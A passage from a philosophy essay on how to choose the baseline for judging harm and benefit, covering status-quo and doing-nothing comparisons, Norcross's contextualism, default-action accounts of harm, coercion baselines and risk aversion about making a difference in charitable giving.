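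Immerman objects with the case of a pedestrian who skins her knee when a passer-by pushes her out of the way of a car. Zhou can accept that the push harmed her in one respect, because his account is meant to cover only that kind of harm. Perry similarly says that when a rescuer has to break someone's arm to save their life, the broken arm is a harm that saving the life may justify. It is harder to see how a comparison with the status quo could show that the push also benefited the pedestrian. She was alive both before and after it, so comparing the two moments shows only a skinned knee.

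Death is hard to judge against the status quo because the dead have no condition to compare with their earlier one, unless we stipulate that their welfare is zero. With that stipulation, dying is a loss for anyone whose life was going well, but the size of the loss is hard to measure. Unruh suggests, as a deliberately simple illustration, multiplying the welfare lost by how long the loss lasts, so that a fall from 100 to 50 for ten years scores 500. Death is permanent, so by this formula every happy person's death is an infinite loss, whether it comes at 20 or at 90. Most people think that death at 20 is a greater loss, and the obvious reason is that the young person would otherwise have lived longer.

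### Scoring the embankment crews

These accounts deal with injuries, but the flood figures are probabilities. Zhou (2024) reports in *Undesirably risky affairs* that, on the dominant view, exposing someone to a risk of harm is not itself a harm, though he argues that an unwanted risk can be one. To avoid that dispute, we can treat the percentages as average losses. If a flood would reduce the town's welfare by 100 units, a 2% annual risk reduces it by an average of 2 units a year.

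The table compares the town with the ageing embankment to the town with the new reservoir upstream. Both towns start with a 2% risk, and a minus sign means the risk has fallen.

| Town and crew | Next year's risk | Against this year (2%) | Against doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing embankment, idle crew | 10% | +8 | 0 |
| Ageing embankment, crew patches | 5% | +3 | −5 |
| New reservoir, idle crew | 0.5% | −1.5 | 0 |
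| New reservoir, crew digs clumsily | 1% | −1 | +0.5 |

Measured against this year's risk, the crew that patched the embankment appears to have made its town less safe, even though it halved a growing risk, while the crew that did nothing is credited with a 1.5-point improvement. The clumsy crew also counts as having helped, although it doubled the risk its town would otherwise have faced. Within each town the crews are still ranked correctly, because the drift is the same for both. But if a ministry ranked all four crews by the change since last year, the clumsy crew would finish well ahead of the one that patched the embankment. People whose job is to hold back a worsening problem would rank poorly, and the best way to rank well would be to work somewhere that was already improving.

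Zhou's causal condition removes some of these errors. Wear caused the rise in risk at the ageing embankment, so the patch no longer counts as a harm. The reservoir caused the fall in risk in the other town, so the idle crew there no longer gets credit for it. But the patch did not bring the risk below 2%. If benefit mirrors harm, so that an act benefits people only by causing them to be better off than before, then the patch did no good and is judged the same as doing nothing. The clumsy digging still doesn't count as a harm, since it left nobody worse off than last year.

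Measuring against the status quo also credits an intervention with benefits that would have come anyway. Suppose the residents would have rebuilt the ageing embankment themselves if the crew had not. The crew rebuilds it, cutting the risk from 2% to 1%, and gets credit for the full percentage point, although the town would have been just as safe without the crew. This is the case of the two fires with a good outcome instead of a bad one. Ignoring what would have happened anyway seems right when we ask whether the owner lost his house, but much less so when the town is deciding whether the crew was worth its wages.

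### From the present state to the present course

An obvious fix is to measure from where things were heading instead of where they stood. The patient was heading for −40 and the town for 10%, so by this measure the doctor and the patching crew both helped.

Perry considers a similar idea because of two cases that worry him. In one, somebody prevents a patient's body from healing. In the other, somebody does something to a woman before she conceives that later stops her fetus from developing two arms. Neither victim loses anything they had, yet both seem to be harmed. Perry suggests, very tentatively, that each lost a natural potential, since bodies tend to heal and fetuses tend to grow two arms if nothing interferes. Judith Thomson, whom Unruh cites, similarly suggested that the drug in the delayed recovery case leaves the patient with worse prospects than before.

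Perry admits that this is "slippery ground". Whenever someone would have been better off without an event, the event can be described as interfering with a potential, which turns the historical account into a counterfactual one. He hopes to prevent this by requiring that the potential belong to the nature of the being affected. That might work for arms. An embankment's natural tendency is to crumble, and if we counted thwarting a harmful tendency as a benefit, the patch could earn 5 points. But it earns the same 5 points against doing nothing, because the embankment follows its natural tendency when the crew stays at home.

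Anyone measuring from the present course also has to decide whether it includes the crew's yearly patch. Including it gives no credit to a crew that has always been diligent, while excluding it means somebody has to model an embankment that nobody repairs. Either choice loses the advantage of measuring from something people can inspect.

The status quo baseline still differs from the doing-nothing baseline in one way. A course is a forecast made beforehand, whereas a counterfactual includes whatever happened later. Suppose the forecast risk was 10%, but the year turns out unusually dry, so the patched embankment carries a risk of 3% and an untouched one would have carried 6%. The risk is 7 points below the forecast but only 3 points below what it would have been had the crew done nothing. The other 4 points are due to the weather. The town can write the forecast down before work starts, which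 is an advantage because neither the crew nor its critics then know how the year will go. But the crew also gets credit for the dry weather, much as the idle crew did for the reservoir. The town can remove that credit only by asking how an untouched embankment would have fared in the same dry year.

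## The case that neither zero is privileged

Norcross rejects an assumption shared by people who measure from doing nothing and people who measure from the status quo, that one comparison is the right one. In his view, an act can be better or worse than the agent's alternatives, by a little or a lot, but beyond these comparisons there is no basic fact about whether the act was good or did harm.

### Running out of candidates

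Norcross first made this argument about goodness, in *Good and bad actions* (1997). He held that under consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results, we can call an act better or worse only in comparison with its possible alternatives. Strictly speaking, then, a consequentialist cannot even rank one person's act above another's. A ministry that wanted to rank the repair crews of different towns would first have to choose a zero for each town, and the basic moral facts would not determine which zero to choose. *Morality by Degrees* extends the argument to harm.

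Norcross (2008), in *Utility, Determinism, and Possibility*, argues by elimination. If a good act makes the world better and a harmful act makes someone worse off, we have to ask "than what?" He first considers how things were before the act, but thinks the case of a doctor who slows a patient's decline rules out that baseline. He concludes that consequentialists should compare possible worlds, not earlier and later times.

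The next candidate is how things would have gone if the agent had not performed the act. *Morality by Degrees*, as Eggleston summarises it, considers three readings of this. On the first two, the agent is inactive or absent. Norcross rejects both because they imply that the visitor who presses button 99 benefits the victim. On the third, we look at the possible world most like ours in which the act does not occur. He rejects this too, because it implies that Knight's choking of the philosopher is a benefit.

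The remaining candidate for the zero point is the best available act. Norcross imagines ten people trapped in a burning building. An agent can bring them out one at a time, but every trip is exhausting and dangerous. She rescues nine and stops, burned and worn out, though she could have gone back for the tenth. If any act short of the best were bad, her rescue of nine people would be bad, and hardly anyone would say that.

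People seem to compare this rescue with saving nobody, but the visitor's choice with sparing the victim all pain. Norcross concludes that the point of comparison varies with the situation and that no general formula can identify it. He argues by elimination, so his argument fails if he wrongly ruled out even one option. Eggleston agrees with him about Knight but disagrees about button 99, and anyone who can accept that the visitor benefited the victim can use doing nothing as the point of comparison.

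The argument also applies differently to the two zeros. Doing nothing is usually one of the agent's options, so it can still serve as a point of comparison. The status quo is a condition of the world rather than an option. For example, none of the embankment crew's options would keep the risk at this year's level, so comparing those options never involves that level.

Even this kind of comparison needs a list of options, which can be hard to draw up. In an example Norcross takes from Frances Howard-Snyder, innocent lives depend on whether she, a philosophy professor, beats the chess champion Anatoly Karpov. Some sequence of moves would beat him, and she could make every move in it if she chose to. Yet most of us would say she cannot beat him. So the list cannot include everything an agent would succeed in doing if she chose to.

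### A father's will

Norcross still wants to make sense of ordinary talk about harm. He holds that an act harms a person if and only if it leaves them worse off than they would have been had the agent performed the appropriate alternative. Which alternative is appropriate depends on the conversation in which someone makes the judgment. Philosophers call this kind of view contextualism.

In Norcross's main example, a father writes his first will and leaves his son half of his estate. Without a will, the son would have inherited everything. The father could also have left him everything in the will, or nothing.

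Suppose people are discussing the son's plans to invest the whole estate, which he had expected to inherit. They will naturally compare the will with his inheriting everything. By that comparison he is half an estate worse off, so they speak truly if they say his father harmed him. Now suppose they are discussing how badly he has treated his father, and they all agree he deserves nothing. They will naturally compare the will with one that cuts him out. By that comparison he is half an estate better off, so they speak truly if they say his father benefited him.

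According to Norcross, these two claims do not contradict each other because they express different comparisons. Two people who say "today is a good day to die" on different days are likewise talking about different days.

Someone who takes doing nothing as the zero would say that the will harmed the son, since he would have had everything if his father had written nothing. They would add that the second group has confused benefiting a man with treating him better than he deserves. The example shows that people talk in both ways, but it doesn't prove that both groups are right. It does show that little depends on which group is right, since everyone can agree that the son got part of the estate and that his father could have left him all of it or none.

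### What the conversation makes salient

Norcross gives salience a large role in choosing the appropriate alternative. An alternative is salient, roughly, to the extent that the people talking are consciously thinking about it. He imagines that the businessman Ross Perot gives $1,000 to help homeless people in Dallas. Perot never gives more than $1,000 a month, and he had meant to spend this month's money on finishing a dam for a drought-stricken village in Somalia. So the dam takes a month longer, and twenty children die of dehydration.

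People who know all the same facts may judge Perot's donation differently depending on what they have just been discussing. If they have been saying how rarely he gives anything, they will probably compare his donation with a smaller one or none, and call it good. If they have been talking about the dam, they will probably compare it with the donation to Somalia, and may well call it bad.

But salience alone cannot make an alternative appropriate. Norcross describes comic-book fans who spend hours imagining that their friend Ben has Spider-Man's powers. Ben arrives late because his grandmother had fallen and he had to drive through heavy traffic to help her up. His friends tell him that he harmed her, since he could have reached her much sooner by swinging from building to building. That alternative is salient to them, but the comparison is absurd because Ben cannot swing between buildings.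 Norcross suggests adding something like the principle that "ought implies can". This is in tension with another claim in the same paper, that conversational context can make an alternative appropriate even if the agent could not, strictly speaking, have taken it. He needs that claim in case determinism is true and nobody could ever have acted differently.

Limiting the alternatives to things the agent could do would still not exclude enough. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong imagines a defence lawyer who argues that his client did a good deed by killing only three people when he could have killed five. The client could have killed five, and the jury is now considering that alternative, but that doesn't make the killings good. Sinnott-Armstrong asks why an alternative is appropriate in one conversation and not in another, since reasonable people could easily disagree.

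Norcross replies with a variant of the fire in which the agent rescues seven people out of ten. One speaker calls this good and another calls it bad, because they differ over how much we can reasonably expect of a rescuer. He compares them to two people who disagree about whether Steve Nash, a six-foot-three basketball player, is tall. One means tall for a Canadian man and the other means tall for a professional player, so both can be right.

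The comparison works less well for the rescue. The two people discussing Nash will stop arguing once they have explained what they mean, but the two discussing the rescue could explain themselves fully and still disagree about what we can expect of someone in a burning building. Norcross accepts that people can disagree about expectations, and thinks this is no worse than disagreeing about how tall professional players usually are. But if reasonable expectations determine the alternative, the conversation matters mainly because it shows which norms the speakers accept.

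### True yesterday, false today

Eggleston doubts that the word "harm" works as Norcross says. Suppose someone discusses the same act on two consecutive days, knowing all the facts both times. Eggleston argues that if contextualism is correct, she might truthfully say on the second day that she spoke truly when she called the act a harm the day before, but that it was not a harm. He thinks this sounds false in the same way as "Yesterday I truly said that it happened in Colorado, but it didn't happen in Colorado."

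Norcross answers by distinguishing between quoting words and reporting what someone said. If I say "I claimed yesterday that it happened here, and that was true, but it did not happen here", I contradict myself. But the sentence "it happened here" could have been true when I said it yesterday if I was somewhere else. He thinks Eggleston's example sounds so strange because we easily confuse quoting with reporting.

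Eggleston also objects that contextualism would require speakers to know too much about conversations. Someone could know everything about an act and its effects and still not know whether a remark made about it yesterday was true. Norcross points out that we accept this with other words. If a politician tells two audiences "my proposal is popular", meaning popular with them, we need to know something about each audience to tell whether she is right. He adds that such doubts about harm would be rare. If someone pokes a man in the eye with a sharp stick, nearly every conversation about it will compare the poke with an alternative that leaves the man better off.

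Eggleston's most general objection is that competent speakers know that what "I" and "here" refer to depends on context, but nobody seems to know this about "harm". He asks for examples of other words that people once wrongly thought had a fixed standard. Norcross offers "polite" and "sacrilegious", and also argues that philosophers disagree so much about harm that any account of it, including Eggleston's, implies that most people misunderstand the word.

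These replies show only that "harm" could work like "polite". One way to test whether it does is to have both sides in a dispute spell out their comparisons and see whether they still disagree. In the case of the will, the only thing left to argue about is what the son deserved, which supports Norcross. In the case of the burning building, they still disagree about something that seems to matter.

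Eggleston also mentions that courts awarding damages for civil wrongs need a definite answer to whether a particular act harmed a particular person. Norcross does not take this up in his reply, but a contextualist could say that the law can fix one comparison for all claims of a certain kind, as it fixes one age of adulthood. A householder with a flooded kitchen would then get a definite answer. The law cannot leave the choice of comparison to salience, because each side's lawyers would draw attention to whichever alternative suited them.

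### Stating the contrast

Sinnott-Armstrong proposes that we could avoid the problem by always saying what we are comparing an act with, a view he calls contrastivism. On this view, it was good to rescue nine people rather than eight, and bad to rescue nine rather than ten. He will not say whether the rescue was simply good, because that would assume that some alternatives really are the relevant ones. Norcross finds this view hard to tell apart from his own, since on both the basic moral facts are comparisons. The two views differ over whether someone who says only "that was good" can be saying something true.

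Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, builds the contrast into the definition of harm. An event *c*, as opposed to some alternative *c\**, harms a person if and only if

1. *c* rather than *c\** causes outcome *e* rather than outcome *e\**, and
2. the person is worse off in *e* than they would have been in *e\**.

Northcott takes the first condition to mean that *e\** would have happened if *c\** had. Patching the embankment rather than doing nothing therefore does no harm, but patching it rather than rebuilding it does. The question of whether patching harms the town is incomplete until someone specifies the contrast. The answer is then as objective as any claim about what would have happened.

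This helps when people disagree without noticing that they have different alternatives in mind. Northcott discusses two assassins, Captain and Assistant, stalking a victim. Captain shouts "fire!" and Assistant shoots, but the victim hears the shout, ducks and survives. The shout saved her if Captain would otherwise have signalled silently by raising a finger, but not if he would otherwise have given no signal, since Assistant would then never have fired.

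Stating the contrast leaves some cases unexplained. Suppose a loan shark breaks a man's legs just before some hired thugs arrive to do the same. The man's legs would have been broken even if the loan shark had stayed away, yet people readily say that the loan shark harmed him. Northcott replies that people's judgments vary across cases with this same structure. In one, a hotel guest returns an unused drinks coupon, and the receptionist gives it to a new guest, whose free drink makes him ill. The receptionist had plenty of other coupons to give him, and people typically say that returning this one did no harm. Northcott suspects that the way we describe such cases misleads us, but he does not claim to have explained them.

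Contrastivism also leads to frustrating advice. Sinnott-Armstrong imagines a donor who asks whether to give $1,000 and learns only that it would be better than giving $100 and worse than giving $10,000. This answer is accurate, and it might be all a moral theory should provide. But people who ask whether an act did harm usually have no alternative in mind to compare it with, so someone has to supply one.

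Northcott thinks that norms usually determine which comparison we make. In his example, he asks a friend to water his plants while he is away, but the friend forgets and the plants die. The plants would have lived if either the friend or the Queen of England had watered them, but only the friend seems to have harmed him. We naturally compare what happened with a world in which the friend waters the plants, because that is what we expected of the friend. Northcott cites research which found that people tend to pick out as causes things that are unusual, morally notable or not working properly.

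### What is owed and what is expected

In *Counterfactual harm*, Jonathan Richens and colleagues measure harm against a "default action", which the person asking the question has to specify. In one of their examples, as in Batman's case, Alice decides not to give Bob some golf clubs. She has no obligation to give him anything, so the default is that she keeps them, and she does no harm. In another, Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs. The default is now that she hands them over, so she harms him by withholding them.

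Using doing nothing or the status quo as the baseline doesn't distinguish these cases, at least if we start measuring after Bob has paid, because Alice does nothing in both and Bob has no clubs before or after. If the default depends on what people owe, one failure to act can also be harmful while another is not. Richens and colleagues contrast a doctor who fails to give a patient the treatment that clinical guidelines require with a passing bystander who has no duty of care. Only the doctor has done harm, even though both patients die.

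Their measure of harm is the average of

max(0, welfare under the default action − actual welfare).

This measure of harm counts people whom an act leaves worse off than the default, but not those it leaves better off. In one example, half of all patients with a disease recover without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the others, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the remaining 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive. Compared with no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody, but Treatment 2 harms 10% of all patients, because half of those it kills would otherwise have recovered.

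If the factors behind recovery, resistance and allergy are independent, as Richens and colleagues assume, the same calculation gives the following results for other defaults. Each figure is the share of patients who die but would have lived under the default.

| Default action | Harmed by Treatment 1 | Harmed by Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 10% |
| Treatment 1 | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 16% | 0% |

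Moving the zero of a utility scale does not change how the options rank, but changing the default here reverses which treatment does more harm. This can happen because the measure counts only losses.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), use a default level of welfare instead of a default action. On their definition, an event harms someone if it leaves them below the default level and, compared with some alternative event, causes a worse outcome instead of a better one. In one of their examples, a customer who decides not to tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, because the default is set at the waiter's welfare with a tip. In European countries where waiters don't expect tips, the customer does no harm.

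They also object to default actions. Suppose a doctor prescribes the medicine that guidelines recommend, and the patient has a very rare reaction far worse than the original illness. If prescribing the medicine is the default, the doctor counts as having done no harm, because the prescription is being compared with itself. Richens and colleagues reply that the default need not be what the guidelines require, and that to find out whether the drug itself is harmful, we should compare it with no drug.

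Default welfare also faces an objection. Suppose a thief takes money from Bob and a sympathetic colleague replaces it. Bob is back where he started, so if that is the default level, the theft did not harm him.

Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing the default. They count this as a strength because it lets people say exactly where they disagree, though the definition doesn't resolve the disagreement. They apply it to a self-driving car that injures its driver, Bob, by steering into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car. Suppose Bob's welfare is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the other car. If the default is 1, the car harmed him. The manufacturer can reply that the car's only other option was the worse crash. Bob thinks he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him, so he adds an alert to the list of options.

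Beckers and colleagues wrote partly for regulators, and they counted more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the European Commission's proposal for its AI Act. But a regulator who adopted their definition of harm would still have to set the default, which limits the definition's use in law.

What people owe can also differ from what we normally expect of them. Robert Nozick ran into this difficulty in "Coercion" (1969) when he tried to distinguish threats from offers. He compared a proposal with the "normal and expected" course of events. The proposal is a threat if it makes the consequences of someone's action worse than they would have been in that course, and an offer if it makes them better. Most philosophical accounts of coercion since then have used a baseline of this kind, according to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*.

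"Expected" can mean either what usually happens or what morality requires. Nozick imagines a slave-owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. Nozick calls this proposal a threat. It is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because the owner should not be beating anyone.

*Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* discusses a case with the opposite result. A drug supplier usually sells an addict a dose for $20, but now says he will do so only if the addict also performs some disagreeable task. If morality requires him to supply no drug at all, then by that standard he is making an offer. Nozick suggests that it is a threat, because the addict could normally buy the dose without doing the task.

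Nozick's rule for such conflicts was to use whichever course of events the recipient would prefer. That gives the results he wanted, but it is hard to see why the recipient's preference should decide between two otherwise unrelated standards.

Harry Frankfurt objected to using the normal course of events as the baseline. The teaching handout *Coercion* (2026) explains that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they were used to being, but he is only making them a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline" instead, which removes the proposer's contribution to what happens. This is close to asking how things would go if the proposer did nothing.

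### Whether wrongness can set the baseline

Measuring harm from what the agent owes has a deeper problem. Many people think that acts are often wrong *because* they do harm. The natural explanation of why Knight must not choke Phil, for example, is that it would harm him. But on this measure, choking counts as harm because it leaves Phil worse off than he would have been if Knight had done his duty, which was not to choke him. The explanation is circular, because we need the duty to identify the harm that is supposed to explain it.

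The shop clerk's case avoids the circularity. She has to hand over the clubs because Bob paid for them, and we can say this without mentioning harm. But then the harm doesn't help explain why she acted wrongly. She wronged Bob by keeping what he had bought, and we call the result a harm because she wronged him.

Accounts of coercion face the same difficulty. *Coercive Wage Offers* holds that coercion is ultimately wrong because it undermines freedom. Nozick's later work set the baseline by people's prior rights. On that approach, we have to settle who has a right to what before we can say whether a proposal is coercive, so we cannot first learn that someone's rights are at stake by finding that the proposal is coercive.

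We could avoid the circularity by basing the zero point only on what usually happens, which we can find out without making a moral judgment. But then beating a slave who is beaten every day would not count as harming him, and sparing him for a day would count as a benefit.

We could also measure harm in two stages. The first would use doing nothing as the baseline to explain basic duties, such as the duty not to choke people. Payments, promises and jobs create further duties, and these could set the baseline for the clerk and the lifeguard in the second stage. This avoids the circularity, because harm in the first stage does not depend on any duty. But it makes doing nothing the more basic zero. Immerman would also ask why we need the second stage, when we can say that the clerk and the lifeguard acted wrongly without doing harm.

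Norcross avoids the circularity by giving up the idea that harm explains anything basic. He allows moral concerns to influence which alternative counts as appropriate, so calling an act harmful already reflects a moral view. He can do this because he thinks the basic moral facts are comparisons between options, which involve neither harm nor wrongness. He argues that once we know the visitor could have pressed 0 as easily as 99, we know all we need to know about the morality of her choice, and that the choice is no better because she technically benefited the victim.

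This is harder to accept for anyone who relies on the concept of harm to settle another question. Eggleston cites John Stuart Mill's principle that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. The principle is meant to help us decide what society may require of people. If we had to know what people owe one another before we could say what harms them, we would already need that answer to apply the principle.

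## Whether the zero changes which option to choose

Measuring results from doing nothing can change which option looks best to some people, because the result of doing nothing varies. An idle crew may see a flood one year and none the next, so the amount subtracted from an option's score depends on what happens. Doing nothing has a single score only on average. The flood example subtracted one number from every option's score, which did not change their order. It therefore seemed to confirm that if morality only ranks a person's options, as Norcross holds, she can make every decision without choosing a zero.

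### Wheat or rice

A town's farmers grow wheat, which grows well in dry years but fails in wet ones. Next year is equally likely to be wet or dry. An adviser can do nothing, give the farmers a fertiliser that helps the wheat a little (option A), or persuade them to plant rice (option B), which does best in wet years. The table gives the value of the harvest.

| Option | Wet year | Dry year | Average |
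|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| A: fertilise the wheat | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| B: plant rice | 12 | 2 | 7 |

An adviser who maximises expected value picks B, which has the highest average. If she measures from doing nothing, she subtracts 0 in a wet year and 10 in a dry one. That lowers every average by 5, so the options score 0, 1 and 2, and B still leads. The same thing happens in every such problem, because

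average(X − N) = average(X) − average(N),

where X is an option's result and N is the result of doing nothing. The last term is the same for all the options, so for this adviser the zero is idle.

There is also a stronger reason to choose B than its higher average. B's worse result (2) is higher than A's (1), and its better result (12) is higher than A's (11). B gives the farmers at least as good a chance as A of reaching a harvest of any given size, and a better chance for some sizes. Decision theorists say that B stochastically dominates A.

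Now suppose the adviser counts losses double, as someone who feels losses more sharply than gains might. Compared with doing nothing, A gains 1 in either year, so it scores 1. B gains 12 in a wet year but loses 8 in a dry one, so it scores ½ × 12 − ½ × 16 = −2. She therefore recommends A, the fertiliser. If she instead measures from a fixed status quo of 0, such as an empty granary, none of the harvests counts as a loss. B, the rice, then scores 7 and A scores 6, so she recommends the rice.

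A constant zero can never lead her to choose a dominated option. Ranked from worst to best, A's results are 1 and 11, and B's are 2 and 12. Subtracting the same constant from all four leaves each of B's results higher than A's corresponding result, so each also scores higher under any rule that prefers more to less, however heavily it weights losses. When she measures from doing nothing, she subtracts 10 from B's low result but 0 from A's, because the low results come in different years. Her scores then depend partly on whether a result comes in a year when the farmers would have done well anyway, while stochastic dominance depends only on how likely each result is.

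A constant zero can still affect her choice when neither option dominates. Suppose she can have 5 for certain or an even chance of 0 or 11. The gamble scores 5.5 and the certain option scores 5 when both are measured from 0. If they are measured from 5 and losses count double, the gamble scores −2 and the certain option scores 0. If she is unsure how much grain the farmers have now, the status quo zero also varies from one possibility to another.

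### The wish to make a difference

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that many well-meaning people have preferences that would lead them to choose a dominated option without meaning to. They call a person purely benevolent if she prefers one thing to another exactly when it is better. Someone with difference-making preferences instead prefers whatever makes her own contribution larger.

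"Contribution" can mean what a person brings about personally. In one of their examples, Jacinta sees a child in danger of drowning and jumps in quickly so that she can be the rescuer instead of Abdullah, who is better placed to help. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Greaves gives a less dramatic example. An animal lover might take a job in a shelter even though she could work in a bank and donate enough to pay for three shelter workers.

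Measuring from doing nothing corrects Jacinta's mistake, because the child would have had a better rescuer without her. But it can still lead to odd wishes. Suppose Jon is about to help after a landslide. If the disaster is severe, his help will save 6 people and 14 will die; if it is mild, his help will save 2 and 1 will die. If he wants to make the biggest possible difference, he will hope for the severe one. Greaves and colleagues compare him to a patient who hopes for a disease that will take 14 years off his life even with therapy, instead of one that will take 1, because therapy would win back 6 years instead of 2. They grant that Jon's wish cannot lead him to act badly, because he does not control the landslide, and if he did, the deaths it caused would count against the difference he made.

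The problem becomes serious when people are risk-averse about the difference they make. A person is risk-averse about some quantity if she prefers a guaranteed amount of it to a gamble with the same average. Greaves and colleagues imagine Mustafa, who has $1,000 and might give to either or both of two health charities. He thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no net good in the long run, and that one does slightly more good on average. Giving everything to that one would maximise expected value. Splitting the money might cut the chance that his gift achieves nothing from 50% to 25%, which is a reason to split if he dislikes the thought of wasting it. He would not have this reason if he were risk-averse only about how well the world goes.

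Their own example of a dominated choice involves no losses, so the problem can arise without counting losses double. In it, a coin toss decides the value of the outcome, and x is a small bonus.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Difference from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 either way |
| B | 10 | 20 + x | 0 or 20 + x |

A benevolent person should prefer B to A. An option C that gave 10 on heads and 20 on tails would offer the same chances of the same outcomes as A, so it would be an equally good prospect. B is never worse than C and is better on tails, so B is also better than A.

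A person who is risk-averse about the difference she makes may still choose A. If she scores each possible difference by its square root, A scores √10 and B scores ½√(20 + x), so she picks A whenever x is below 20. When x is 19, for example, she picks A even though its average outcome is much lower than B's (15 rather than 24.5).

The argument relies on the premise that a benevolent person cares how likely each outcome is, but not which side of the coin brings it about. That is hard to deny if she cares only about how the world turns out. Someone who rejects it has to say that she values 20 units of good less when the coin lands heads, and heads differs from tails only in that she would have had less to do with the result.

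### When everyone plays safe

When two people are both cautious, their combined result can also be worse than if both had taken a risk. Greaves and colleagues describe two donors, Rio and Renzo, who each choose between two projects, Safe and Risky. Safe saves two lives for certain but does a small harm equal to losing x lives. Risky has an equal chance of saving four lives or none. If both donors choose Risky, exactly one of them succeeds.

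If both donors choose Safe, the total is 4 − 2x. If both choose Risky, the total is 4 for certain. But each donor prefers Safe if he is averse enough to the risk of saving nobody himself. With square roots again, Safe scores √(2 − x) and Risky scores ½√4 = 1, so each picks Safe as long as x is below 1. At x = 0.9, they save the equivalent of 2.2 lives between them instead of 4.

Caution can lower the total even when the risks are not perfectly opposed. Suppose 100 such donors have risky projects that succeed or fail independently, and x is 0.5. If they all play safe, the total is 150. If they all take the risk, the total averages 200 and has about a 0.6% chance of falling below 150. Playing safe spares each donor an even chance of failure, but almost certainly leaves the total lower than if they had all taken the risk.

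Benevolent people can also end up with a poor joint result. Two friends who want to meet for lunch may go to different restaurants because each guesses wrongly where the other will go. Greaves and colleagues define strong collective defeat in a way that excludes such bad luck. It occurs when people agree on all the probabilities and yet, in some situation, every stable combination of their choices is certain to turn out worse than some other combination. A combination is stable if nobody would want to change their own choice given what the others do. People who maximise the expected value of the same scale of goodness cannot suffer strong collective defeat, because the combination with the highest expected value is always stable, since nobody could improve on it by changing only their own choice.

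Greaves acknowledges in her talk that a sceptic may not be troubled by this, since neither donor can make both of them switch. The coin example is harder to dismiss because it involves only one person. The donors could also avoid the problem by becoming averse to risk in what they achieve *together*. Greaves and colleagues doubt that this position is stable, because there is no obvious reason to stop at two donors, and once the group includes everyone, its members simply care about how well things go.

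Part of the problem also arises for people who dislike not knowing the odds. Suppose two donors bet on opposite colours, and each can draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls or from one with an unknown mixture. A winning bet saves 10 lives if drawn from the known urn and slightly more if drawn from the unknown one. If both use the unknown urn, one of them is certain to win the larger prize, but a donor who dislikes unknown odds about his own contribution will choose the known urn. Greaves and colleagues find no violation of stochastic dominance in this case, so this attitude is somewhat easier to defend than aversion to known risks.

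### Insurance against catastrophe

Insurance shows how differently the two kinds of risk aversion treat rare disasters. Suppose a householder below the embankment owns a house worth 100 and faces a 2% chance that a flood will destroy it. The town offers full cover at a subsidised price of 1.5. Anyone averse to risk in her wealth will buy it, because it leaves her with 98.5 for certain instead of an average of 98. But compared with not insuring, the policy loses 1.5 in 98% of cases and gains 98.5 in the other 2%. The average is +0.5, or −0.97 if losses count double. Someone who is loss-averse to that degree about the difference the policy makes will therefore turn it down.

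Work to avert a catastrophe is like insurance in that it usually makes no difference and helps only when doing nothing would have ended terribly. Greaves and colleagues imagine Evie, who thinks that spending $1,000 on preventing human extinction has the highest expected value, although the chance that her money prevents extinction is perhaps one in a trillion trillion. Many people in her position prefer to give to a health charity and explain this as caution. If they were cautious about the fate of humanity, they might well choose to spend the money on preventing extinction instead.

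Such work can also backfire. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group, built an online model for comparing projects across causes. Its default settings gave a small project on AI misalignment a 96.4% chance of having no effect on the risk of extinction. Any effect it did have was 70% likely to be good, and a bad effect was 30% as large as a good one. If a good effect scores +100, the project has a 2.52% chance of +100, a 1.08% chance of −30 and otherwise scores 0, for an average of about 2.2.

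Counting harms double lowers this only to +1.9. In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched a fund whose model scores options under eight attitudes to risk. The harshest treatment of harm in Rethink Priorities' published definitions multiplies outcomes below zero by 5, and the project would still score +0.9 under it.

A different sort of caution does turn it negative. Buchak's theory of risk aversion builds up a score in steps from the worst outcome and shrinks the probability of reaching each step. If we square those probabilities, the project scores

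−30 + 30 × 0.9892² + 100 × 0.0252² ≈ −0.6.

Squaring barely changes the value of the likely step from −30 to 0, but it cuts the unlikely step from 0 to 100 to a fortieth of its value. Someone who squares probabilities would want a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people before giving up a certain rescue of 10, whereas an expected-value maximiser would want 1%. The project therefore fails mainly because success is improbable, which leaves the small chance of harm enough to bring its value below zero.

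Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a 2023 report by Laura Duffy, applied several such rules to a range of projects. The table gives her scores in orders of magnitude per $1,000. A score of 5 means at least 100,000 units of value, and −5 means worse than −100,000. Units differ between columns, so only scores in the same column are comparable. The catastrophe projects in the table have effects lasting between 10,000 and 100,000 years.

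| Project | Expected value | Difference-making, extra weight on worst-ranked results | Difference-making, extra weight on large harms | Avoiding the worst states of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier catastrophe project | 5 | −5 | −5 | 4 |
| Safer catastrophe project | 4 | −3 | −2 | 3 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The riskier catastrophe project falls from the top of the list to the bottom when the cautious donor measures from doing nothing, but stays at the top if she is cautious about the state of the world. This doesn't take much caution. If a donor wants a 3% chance of saving 1,000 people before she gives up a certain rescue of 10, then by the rule in the third column she would fund none of the catastrophe projects Duffy considered. The effect also appears outside extinction risk. A campaign for road safety laws with a 24%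 chance of success had about the same expected value as malaria nets, but low to moderate aversion to making no difference cut its value relative to the nets by at least half.

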